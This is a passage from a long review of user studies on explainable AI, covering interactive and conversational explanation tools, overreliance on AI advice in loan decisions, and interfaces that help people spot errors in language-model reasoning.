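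*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested how misplaced highlights affect people's ability to predict an AI's output. Its 200 participants saw curves and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and highlights marked that stretch with varying accuracy. People predicted 69% of the answers correctly when the highlights were in the right place, but only 54%, close to guessing, when 70% of the highlighted area was in the right place. Even with perfect highlights, only 14 of 51 people could say afterwards what pattern the AI had used, since the highlights showed where the pattern was but not what it was.

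Weights may also be easier to remember than other descriptions of a whole model. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people either a list of weights or a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a prediction. On wine-quality data, once the explanation was hidden, people who had practised with weights predicted 72.3% of the AI's answers, compared with 63.9% for those who had practised with the tree. The weights group was also better at changing one attribute to flip the AI's answer (43.6% compared with 26.8%).

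On mushroom data, however, people did better with the tree than with the weights while they could see the explanation (78.7% compared with 65.6%). Bin Rawshan and colleagues think this was partly because the features' effects were less linear in that data, and a list of weights describes nonlinear effects poorly.

A list of factors that fits the model badly can be worse than local explanations. In *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024), 160 people learned to predict an AI's estimates of house prices. Some saw one set of factors for all houses, such as the value added by each bathroom. This was too crude for an AI that treated large houses differently from small ones. When these people later predicted the AI's price without an explanation, they were off by $270,000 on average, compared with $173,000 for people who had seen more detailed explanations. Both errors were large, since the average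 house cost about $590,000.

Bo and colleagues proposed teaching a basic rule first and the exceptions afterwards. For example, a bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of an ordinary house and another $51,000 on top of that if the house is large. People who learned the factors this way were about as accurate as those who learned a separate set for each type of house, and they took 47 seconds per house instead of 56. The student model in the fake-review experiment may not have needed such exceptions, since its predictions already matched BERT's on nearly nine reviews in ten.

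Studies of global explanations, which describe the whole model, have had mixed results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that some found better understanding and less overreliance, while others found only a higher workload. The survey links the benefits to tasks such as predicting reoffending, where the connection between the data and the prediction is hard to see. Global explanations add little when people can check an explanation by reading the text. Fake reviews are unusual because people can read the whole text and still not know whether the explanation makes sense.

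### Editing images

Images are harder to edit usefully than tables or text, because a person has to decide which parts of the picture matter. In the bird experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who could direct the model's attention were hardly more accurate than people with static explanations (73.57% vs. 72.68%, p = 0.749). But the experiment didn't test whether people could predict how the model would respond to other parts of a photograph, so they may have learned something about the model that their scores didn't measure. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which interactivity improved people's understanding of a system and their ability to correct its mistakes.

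The bird model was also difficult to learn about by experimenting. It compared each photograph with the 50 most similar ones from its training data, and if the right species was not among them, no choice of patches could produce the right answer. In one example, changing the patches changed the model's prediction from one wrong species of sparrow to another, three times in a row. A user who didn't know about the 50 photographs would have had trouble working out why.

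*Interactivity x Explainability* looked more closely at what people do with such controls. Its 24 participants, who had varying knowledge of birds and machine learning, tried mock-ups of three kinds of explanation for a bird classifier. These were heatmaps, lists of concepts such as "wings", and image regions that the model had supposedly learned to look for. Each kind came in a static version and three interactive ones:

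- Filtering let people hide or reveal parts of the explanation with a slider, according to their importance.
- Overlays named a part of the bird, or showed where it was, when people moved the cursor over the explanation.
- Counterfactual edits let people change six parts of the bird, for instance from a red wing to a blue one, and see how the prediction and explanation changed.

People significantly preferred the overlays to both the static version and the edits. Twelve of the 24 found the edits overwhelming. Six parts with two options each made 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. Eleven people struggled to work out which edit had caused which change. In 61 of the 72 trials with edits, people coped by changing one part at a time and changing it back before trying the next.

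Yet 20 people also said the edits were useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Six were puzzled by the list of concepts until they changed the bird and watched the bars move. Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. But the survey asked only which parts of the bird were most and least important, and people had about two minutes with each explanation, so this was a weak test of what they could learn about the model by editing.

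The researchers recommend allowing only one edit at a time, limiting the number of options and starting from a static view that makes sense by itself. Single edits would be enough if each part of the bird had its own fixed effect on the score, because a person could work out the scores of all 64 birds from the original and six edits. But if the effect of each part also depended on each of the others, a person would need to see the original, the six single edits and all 15 double edits, or 22 birds. Restricting people to single edits would make the display easier to use by hiding those combinations.

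### Should the system suggest the edits?

A system could also choose informative edits itself, as Liu and colleagues proposed. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that free editing gets harder as the number of features grows, and proposes pointing users to the most influential features or the most promising changes. It also notes that people can create unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with 40 prior convictions. An algorithm can restrict its suggestions to realistic cases.

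On the wine data, even people who had practised with the list of weights failed more than half the time when they tried to flip the AI's answer, so suggesting an edit could help many people. But a suggested edit that the user only reads is a static counterfactual explanation, and those have a weak record. In the loan study by Cau and Spano, people said they understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones (p = 0.015).

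*Improving understanding and trust in AI* suggests that counterfactuals may work better with ranges than with single values. Its 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help. The counterfactuals showed how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less. They gave either one value or a range for each feature, and each range covered a tenth of the feature's full span.

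The prediction for the invented 30-year-old defendant flips just above the age of 38. An explanation that gives a single age at which the prediction would be different might give 40, but a reader couldn't tell whether 41 would also work or whether 40 is a quirk of the model. A range of 39 to 44 shows that the prediction is stable around that age, but not where it changes or what happens at 50. A person with a slider could find out both in a few seconds, but only if they thought to try.

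In the first part of the experiment, people saw the AI's price, with or without an explanation, then estimated what the house had sold for. Estimates from people shown ranges were significantly closer to the true price than estimates from people shown no explanation. The improvement for people shown single values was about three quarters as large and not significant (p = 0.079). The range and single-value groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that ranges are better.

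This part may also not have measured understanding of the model, because people could have come closer to the true price by moving their estimates towards the AI's. The group with ranges did rely on the AI more in the last part of the experiment, when people could choose whether to let the AI set the price. The second part tested understanding more directly, because people had to predict the AI's price without seeing it. None of the explanations made a significant difference there, even though people saw the AI's price and the explanation after each of 20 houses.

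Suggested edits might work better if people had to predict the result before seeing it. For example, the display could suggest changing the defendant's age from 30 to 40 and show the new prediction only after people guess whether it will flip. People would not have to come up with a good question themselves, but they would still have to think, which seems to be what helped in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments. A direct test would compare this design with free editing and with suggestions that people only read, with equal time for each. Everyone would then predict the model's answers to new cases without the display.

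## Does asking an AI system questions work better than reading a fixed explanation?

Asking questions works well for finding a specific fact about a model. In one experiment, people also learned more about a model's behaviour by asking questions than by reading the same answers in a report. The evidence on decisions is less favourable. In an experiment with 306 people, those who could question an AI about loan applications were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only its predictions, and they were more likely to give up a correct answer when the AI disagreed.

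### From a question to an explanation

Conversational explanation systems let people type or select a question instead of moving a slider. The software matches the question to an explanation method, runs that method on the model and reports the result in words. For the invented 30-year-old defendant with two arrests and one failure to appear, three questions might produce these answers:

| Question | Method | Answer |
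|---|---|---|
| Which facts matter most? | Feature importance | The failure to appear raises the score by 1.5, and age lowers it by 1.5 |
| What would have to change for the opposite prediction? | Counterfactual | An age of 39 instead of 30 |
| What if there had been only one arrest? | What-if | The score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the prediction stays the same |

A fixed display or a set of sliders could give the same answers. Chat makes them easier to request but no more accurate.

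Much of the later work builds on TalkToModel, a system designed to answer questions about models that classify rows of a table (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*). A language model translates each question into a small programming language with commands such as "filter", "change", "predict" and "explain". The software runs the commands and inserts the results into prewritten sentences.

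In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index were 10 points higher. The software selects the patients, gets the predictions, raises the index and gets the predictions again. The share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the user then asks about "these people", another command looks up the previous filter, so the user doesn't have to repeat the age limit.

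TalkToModel also chooses between several versions of feature importance, which can rank the features differently. It adds small random changes to the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction moves. If f(x) is the model's predicted probability for case x, then

S(k) = average of |f(x) − f(x with random changes to the top k features)|

faithfulness = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(K)

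where K is half the number of features, rounded down. A method that has found the features the model really depends on will get a high total. This checks whether the explanation is true to the model, but not whether the model is right about the patient.

The weak point is translating users' questions into commands. The best language model produced exactly the right commands for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes and 66.4% of those about COMPAS defendants. Newer systems use general-purpose language models that can call functions, so developers don't have to train a separate translator for each dataset. In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave such a model 11 functions, and it picked the right one in 86% to 96% of cases, depending on the test. When they replaced TalkToModel's conversational part with this design and left the explanations unchanged, 30 users completed tasks more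 accurately and in fewer turns.

A language model that writes the answers can introduce a new kind of error by misreporting what the explanation method found. In the SimXAI tests, the method's results fully supported 93.6% of answers in one set and 91.5% in the other. TalkToModel avoids this error by using prewritten sentences. The healthcare system in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) also avoids it, because its language model only selects the functions and never receives the results. This also keeps patient data from the company that runs the language model.

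### Finding a specific fact

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a point-and-click dashboard. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the prediction for a particular patient. Participants could also say they could not determine the answer.

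| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, healthcare workers scored about 79% with the chat and 49% with the dashboard. They also answered faster with the chat. Across both groups, the median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use the chat in future, compared with 54% of the machine learning group. One member of that group preferred to draw conclusions from the data without help.

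Almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. With the chat, they only had to name the patient.

Barbu and colleagues found a similar problem when five people with healthcare backgrounds explored a heart disease model using a chat and a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods. When asked which factor had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most to the model overall, which appeared in a panel next to the patient's own factors. The researchers had recruited ten people but discarded half of the responses because they showed signs of AI use or other cheating,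 so the results can reveal problems but not how common they are.

The chat also confused one participant about which model made the predictions. When asked to describe that model, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a small decision tree that was right about 80% of the time. Someone who mixes up the two may trust the predictions because the chat is fluent. All three participants who gave interviews wanted a tool that combined the chat with the dashboard.

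Chat seems to lose its advantage when people have to combine several facts. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a GPT-4o chat or a dashboard with the same factory data. The managers looked up machine data, not explanations of predictions, but the study still compared asking with searching. The easiest of the three tasks was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the other two required managers to compare and combine more information.

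| | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, dashboard | Seconds, chat | Seconds, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 | 118 |
| Middle task | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 | 181 |
| Hardest task | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 | 339 |

Across all three tasks, accuracy was 75.6% with the chat and 73.0% with the dashboard, not a significant difference. The chat was clearly faster only on the easiest task. Managers found the chat less mentally demanding, but this advantage also shrank after the first task.

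Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard helps with harder tasks because it keeps many figures in view, while a chat gives them one after another and the user has to remember them. Practice could also have helped, because everyone did the tasks in the same order, and people with the dashboard had learned to use it by the time the tasks got harder.

### Learning how a model behaves

People can look up a fact without learning how the model works. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested what people learned about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Unlike most studies of chat-based explanations, theirs included a fixed explanation for comparison.

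Participants first judged a set of people using only their intuition. In the training phase, one group clicked prepared questions about each prediction, and the answers appeared in a chat window. The other group got all the answers at once in a written report. Both groups then guessed the model's prediction for each person in the original set, without seeing any explanations.

The groups did about equally well at the start, but the dialogue group did better at the end (p = 0.004). Going by the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the dialogue group had about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person from the report group. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or how confident they were. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for decisions about defendants, where interactive help seemed more useful but did not improve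 decisions.

The chat used no language model, and people couldn't type their own questions, so the benefit must come from something simpler, such as choosing what to read next or getting the answers in small pieces. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that deciding what to ask made people think harder, and that the full report may have overwhelmed readers.

The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, which is one reason for caution. The researchers excluded people who didn't finish, worked too fast or failed attention checks. They also excluded those who justified their final predictions with "work-life balance", a meaningless feature that the explanations always ranked last. These exclusions came after people had used one of the two formats, so they may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

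What people asked may also matter. The researchers compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with 15 who didn't improve. The best learners asked more questions, typically starting with the most important features and then asking what would happen if a single feature changed. The others often went straight to single features and stopped sooner. More motivated people probably ask more questions and learn more anyway, so this doesn't show that the order of the questions affected learning. Both groups rated the question about changing one feature as the least useful, although the best learners asked it much more often.

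Free conversation can help people understand an explanation they have already seen. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people saw static explanations of three image classifiers and had to choose the one that would be most accurate on new images. All three had made the same predictions on the images shown, so people could compare them only by their explanations. People chose better after discussing the explanations with human experts who posed as an AI system.

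In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the experts with a language model that could also process images. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20. One group chatted with a model trained for these conversations, another chatted with the same model before that training, and the third read about the explanations instead. The group with the trained model improved most in understanding the explanations and in using them to choose between classifiers.

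The trained model also gave more accurate answers than the untrained one. Zhang and colleagues generated practice conversations automatically and used a second model to filter out false statements, though this filter was right only 79.5% of the time in tests. People who need help understanding an explanation can't easily notice a false answer, so the quality of the answers probably matters more than the chance to ask questions.

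### Chat and fixed guidance with the same charts

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat helps people correct a flawed model. Their 42 participants, who had experience of making decisions at work, predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. To weaken the model, the researchers had trained it on too little data, and it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

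All participants saw the model's predictions and charts of how each feature affected them. One group could question a language model about the charts, and the other had fixed written answers to common questions. In the training phase, participants worked through 16 cases, half of them chosen because the model did badly on them. After each case, they received feedback on their own accuracy and the model's. In the prediction phase, they judged new cases without feedback, the chat or the written guidance.

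| | Chat | Fixed guidance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in bikes (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 | Model alone: 120.56 |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% correct | 47% correct | Guessing: 20% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% correct | 31% correct | Guessing: 17% |

None of the differences between chat and fixed guidance was significant. Across all groups, participants' average error was 99.31, significantly lower than the model's. But every group received assistance, so the study doesn't show that either kind helped participants beat the model. Feedback on the training cases may have been enough for them to do so. Participants also knew from the start that the model was unreliable, and anyone who has cycled in a strong wind could have corrected some of its mistakes. The study also didn't test how well people would have done without the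 model, so it can't establish complementary performance.

Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change the result, which seems premature. A rough calculation from their figures gives a margin of error of about 13 bikes either way for the difference between the groups, so the chat could have reduced the average error by up to 10 bikes or increased it by up to 15. People's average error was 21 bikes lower than the model's. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance. The researchers plan a larger study that includes a group without assistance.

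### Questioning an AI about loan decisions

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju tested whether chat improves decisions when an AI gives advice. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 facts such as income and credit history. They decided each case alone, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their answer. Each of the five groups had 61 or 62 people:

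- The control group saw only the prediction.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation, including feature importance, counterfactuals and what-if editing.
- The preset chat group got the same explanations by selecting questions.
- The guided chat group had a similar chat that also referred to the three facts they had named as most important to their first decision.
- The language-model group could type any question to an agent based on GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

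Because the dashboard was also interactive, the experiment compared chat with another way of exploring explanations. No group read a fixed explanation, so the experiment can't show whether asking questions works better than reading one.

| | Control | Dashboard | Preset chat | Guided chat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
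| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time spent (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group would have done better by accepting all of the AI's predictions. All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to agree with the AI and significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the language-model group kept correct answers significantly less often than the dashboard group.

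The averages imply that the control group's final answers matched about 76% of the AI's correct predictions and 70% of its wrong ones, compared with about 87% and 93% in the language-model group. Talking to the agent increased people's acceptance of wrong predictions about twice as much as their acceptance of correct ones, so accuracy hardly changed even though the AI was usually right.

Two details weaken the comparison with the language model. The researchers added that group as a follow-up and had not preregistered it. Each participant also saw only about three cases where the prediction was wrong, and the measure of keeping a correct answer counts only the cases they had first judged correctly, so individual scores are imprecise. The difference between 57% in the control group and 11% in the language-model group is still too large to dismiss.

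The hypothesis tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that chat led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The preset and guided chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard on any measure of understanding, and none of the chats differed significantly from it on trust. The only significant difference in understanding was that the language-model group scored lower on identifying the features that mattered most to the AI. That score was based on the features people said had influenced their own decisions, so it may partly reflect what they cared about rather than what they understood.

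The researchers think the illusion of explanatory depth may explain the overreliance, but they did not test this directly. Fluent wording may also increase reliance without any dialogue, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found with fixed text. The loan results are consistent with an effect of wording, since people using the preset chats were about as good at keeping correct answers as those using the dashboard, and only those using the language model were much worse. But people using the language model could also ask whatever they liked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of free conversation.

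Fluent text doesn't always have this effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, it helped people reject wrong answers to law school questions, but those explanations were easier to check than a prediction about whether a borrower will repay.

The loan chats also lacked the information people most needed, which was how often the AI is wrong about similar applicants. All five explanation methods describe only how the AI reaches its predictions. TalkToModel has a command for finding this error rate. In the diabetes example, it identified a group of 53 patients over 30 for whom 62.3% of the model's predictions were wrong. An answer like that would give a loan officer good reason to doubt the AI, but only if the officer asked for it or the chat showed it unprompted. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju recommend that future chats help people judge whether a particular piece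 of advice is trustworthy.

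## Do interactive displays help people find errors in a language model's reasoning?

Interactive displays seem to help people find errors in short chains of reasoning. But the best evidence comes from one experiment with school mathematics, and its displays also differed from plain text in ways other than being interactive. When people check facts instead of calculations, source documents have helped them reject wrong answers, while written explanations have often made wrong answers more convincing.

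### Checking steps instead of weighing features

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A reader can often check each step on the spot, instead of weighing features as with the invented defendant.

In one school problem, students find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, with 6-inch tiles. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, the length is 10 feet, and the area is 50 square feet. If a solution converted 60 inches to 6 feet, its last step, 6 × 10 = 60, would be correct arithmetic using the wrong width. A reader could spot the conversion error without knowing anything about the model.

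A reader has to check both whether a step follows from earlier ones and whether those earlier steps are true. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that dates the launch of the Hubble telescope to 1992 and subtracts this from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but Hubble was launched in 1990.

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer. This matters less for a chain of thought than for highlights, because a sound derivation supports the answer however the model found it.

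### Four displays of the same solutions

For *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou and colleagues asked students at two US universities to check ten solutions each. One solution was correct. The other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. The solutions had four to seven steps. Students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. The analysis covers 125 students, each of whom saw one of four displays:

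- Plain text showed the problem, all the steps and the answer.
- Stepped text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back.
- Pseudo-code turned each step into a line that resembled a computer program, which students could run line by line while a panel showed the current values.
- The graph drew quantities as boxes and calculations as arrows between them, and students could play it step by step.

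The three interactive displays also put the problem next to the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

| | Plain text | Stepped text | Pseudo-code | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the solution correctly | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Identified the wrong step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Average seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

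Zhou and colleagues report that all three interactive displays were significantly better than plain text on the first two measures. How well people judged solutions did not differ significantly among the three displays, and no display made people significantly faster than plain text did.

### Problems with the scores

A student who answered "incorrect" ten times would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that an even split with all nine error types would have taken 18 questions, which they thought would tire people. But with this imbalance, a display could raise the score just by making students more suspicious.

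The scores can still be used to estimate how many errors students caught. Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a score of 73.5% with plain text means students flagged between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, depending on how they judged the correct one. For the graph, the range is 84% to 95%, so graph users flagged more of the errors than plain-text readers regardless of how either group judged the correct solution. The ranges for stepped text and pseudo-code overlap with the range for plain text.

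Finding the wrong step is a better measure, because someone who called every solution incorrect and picked a step at random would find the error only 14% to 25% of the time. On this measure, the graph was 19 percentage points better than plain text. However, it is unclear from the paper whether the percentages cover all nine wrong solutions or only those a student had flagged, which would leave out the errors that students missed completely.

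Neither measure gives much evidence about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. That left about 31 judgements per display, too few for a useful comparison.

The paper's statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the four groups differed using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and summarises the differences between groups in a number called H. They report the same result, H = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for judging solutions, for finding the wrong step and for time. Three such different outcomes are very unlikely to give the same value, so at least two of the results are probably copying errors. The result for time is the least believable, because the average times differed by at most seven seconds, the standard deviations were around 40 seconds, and no comparison between two displays was significant.

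The main finding doesn't depend on the repeated number, because the comparisons between pairs of displays have their own test statistics. But one of these statistics is also wrong. The paper gives U = 300.8 for finding the wrong step with stepped text. U counts pairs of people in which one outscores the other, with ties counted as half, so it must be a whole number or end in .5. If the error is small, the graph's advantage over plain text could remain significant (p = 0.003 for judging solutions and p < 0.001 for finding the wrong step), but the advantage of stepped text might not (p = 0.047 and p = 0.045).

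Even if all the differences are real, interactivity may not have caused them. A printed graph with the same colours and summary might have worked as well as one with buttons. Comparing the two would test this. The researchers recorded every click, but they don't report whether students who used the buttons more also found more errors.

The task was also easier than real checking. It used school word problems from GSM8K, which undergraduates can check by solving the problems themselves and comparing answers. Current models rarely get such problems wrong, so the errors that people need to catch are rarer and subtler than the planted ones. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking is a different skill from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. They expect their designs to carry over to spreadsheets and medical diagnosis, but they did not test either.

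### More structure can bring more false alarms

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six static formats and measured false alarms. They prompted GPT-5 to solve problems in each format, kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six, and planted errors in some of the solutions. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, worked on school mathematics, logic puzzles or factual questions.

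| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6.0% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22.0% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several chains | 0.0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26.0% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22.0% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14.0% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

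Participants found the highest share of errors and raised the fewest false alarms with the plain chain of thought. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate. That format led to the most false alarms, but participants still found 90.5% of the errors with it, so their choice wasn't unreasonable.

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 solutions wrong. At the rates in the table, readers of plain chains would find 19 of the errors and wrongly flag about 75 correct solutions. Readers of the smaller problems would find 18 and wrongly flag about 204. They would waste far more time and might start to ignore their own doubts.

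These rates are imprecise because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study. The gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably a difference of a handful of judgements. For the factual questions, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats (smaller problems and templates), so the last column doesn't compare all six formats on the same material.

The two experiments' results on structure seem to conflict, but Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in four ways, while Lim and colleagues had the model write different reasoning for each format. A plan or template also gives the reader more text to check. Clarifying how existing steps connect may help readers even if adding steps doesn't.

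People may like a format even if it doesn't help them find errors. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people rated structured reasoning as more useful and easier to use than an ordinary chain of thought. Lim and colleagues' participants also liked structure, but it often made them worse at checking.

### Tools for longer reasoning

Modern reasoning models can write more than a hundred steps, and they often revise or abandon earlier ideas. Shiwei Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, who called this text too long and repetitive. Several couldn't trace conclusions back to their premises. Some already used web searches to check individual steps.

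The researchers built ReasonDiag, a tool that does part of this work. It splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web. To check logic, it translates steps into formulas and runs a program that tests whether the conclusion follows. Two linked diagrams show the suspected errors and the later steps that depend on them. In the Hubble example, the tool would flag the launch date and show that the subtraction relies on it.

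ReasonDiag flags a claim as an error if a web search finds conflicting evidence or none. This catches more mistakes but also produces false alarms that users have to check. Users may also stop checking steps that have no flag. In interviews, sixteen people who tried the tool said it was helpful, but the researchers did not run a controlled test of whether people find more errors with it.

Other designs let people change the reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) displayed a model's reasoning as a tree of topics that users could edit. The 16 participants could quickly spot and interrupt faulty output and steer the model towards answers that suited them. The tasks were decisions with uncertain trade-offs, which often have no single right answer, so the study provides little evidence about finding objective errors.

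### Explanations compared with evidence

Many answers from language models depend on facts that a reader can't check by reading the reasoning more carefully. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and people accepted nine of those wrong answers.

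Participants then repeated the tasks with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer when ChatGPT gave a wrong one only 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers. A language model answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The questions were deliberately hard, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly without help.

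*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied a more routine kind of checking. An AI had extracted facts from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place, and 162 people decided whether each fact was correct. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation by a language model. About 70% of the facts were correct. The figures below for correct and wrong answers are calculated from the paper's reported overall accuracy and how often people accepted the AI's answer.

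| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% |
| | Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% |
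| | Explanation | 98% | 60% |

In both studies, people accepted more answers, both correct and wrong, when they saw explanations. Source links helped people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links reversed most of the drop in accepted wrong answers.

People clicked on a link in only 22% to 28% of cases, so the links may have worked partly as a sign of credibility. Some participants said they were suspicious of answers without links. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, but that sign would be less helpful with a model that cites irrelevant or invented sources.

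Irons and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy, which ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%. But people with explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people with the full article. The explanation group was also the fastest, at 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 for the paragraphs and 46 for the full article. It also trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more than the other groups did, although every group had the same AI.

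The explanations were unusually one-sided because the researchers had instructed the language model to justify each answer, although they told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model still sometimes produced arguments against a wrong answer. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped people more.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made evidence even easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty and two documents they could open on the same screen. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. The study is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

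Participants said they used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The figure for explanations includes the control group, whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and certainty. The gap was smaller among participants who saw an explanation of the verdict (71.0% and 61.4%), and it was not significant among those who saw an explanation of uncertainty. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, a far larger share than clicked on links in the earlier study.

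The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI. Depending on the group, people used 71% to 76% of its correct verdicts and 32% to 39% of its wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone had the documents. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of using the verdict, which was an easy choice for anyone with doubts.

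Reading explanations may partly replace reading evidence. In the control group, 83% of people opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with written explanations. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found a similar effect with displays of a language model's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty for relations between items reduced people's own fact-checking, while marking it for individual words or word fragments increased their agreement with the model.

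A more interactive display of evidence doesn't necessarily make people rely less on a language model. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that splits an answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each with evidence and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. Twenty-six people in research roles edited a language model's drafts using this system and an ordinary display of source passages. They trusted the model less when they used the interactive system, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less.

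### When readers can't judge the argument

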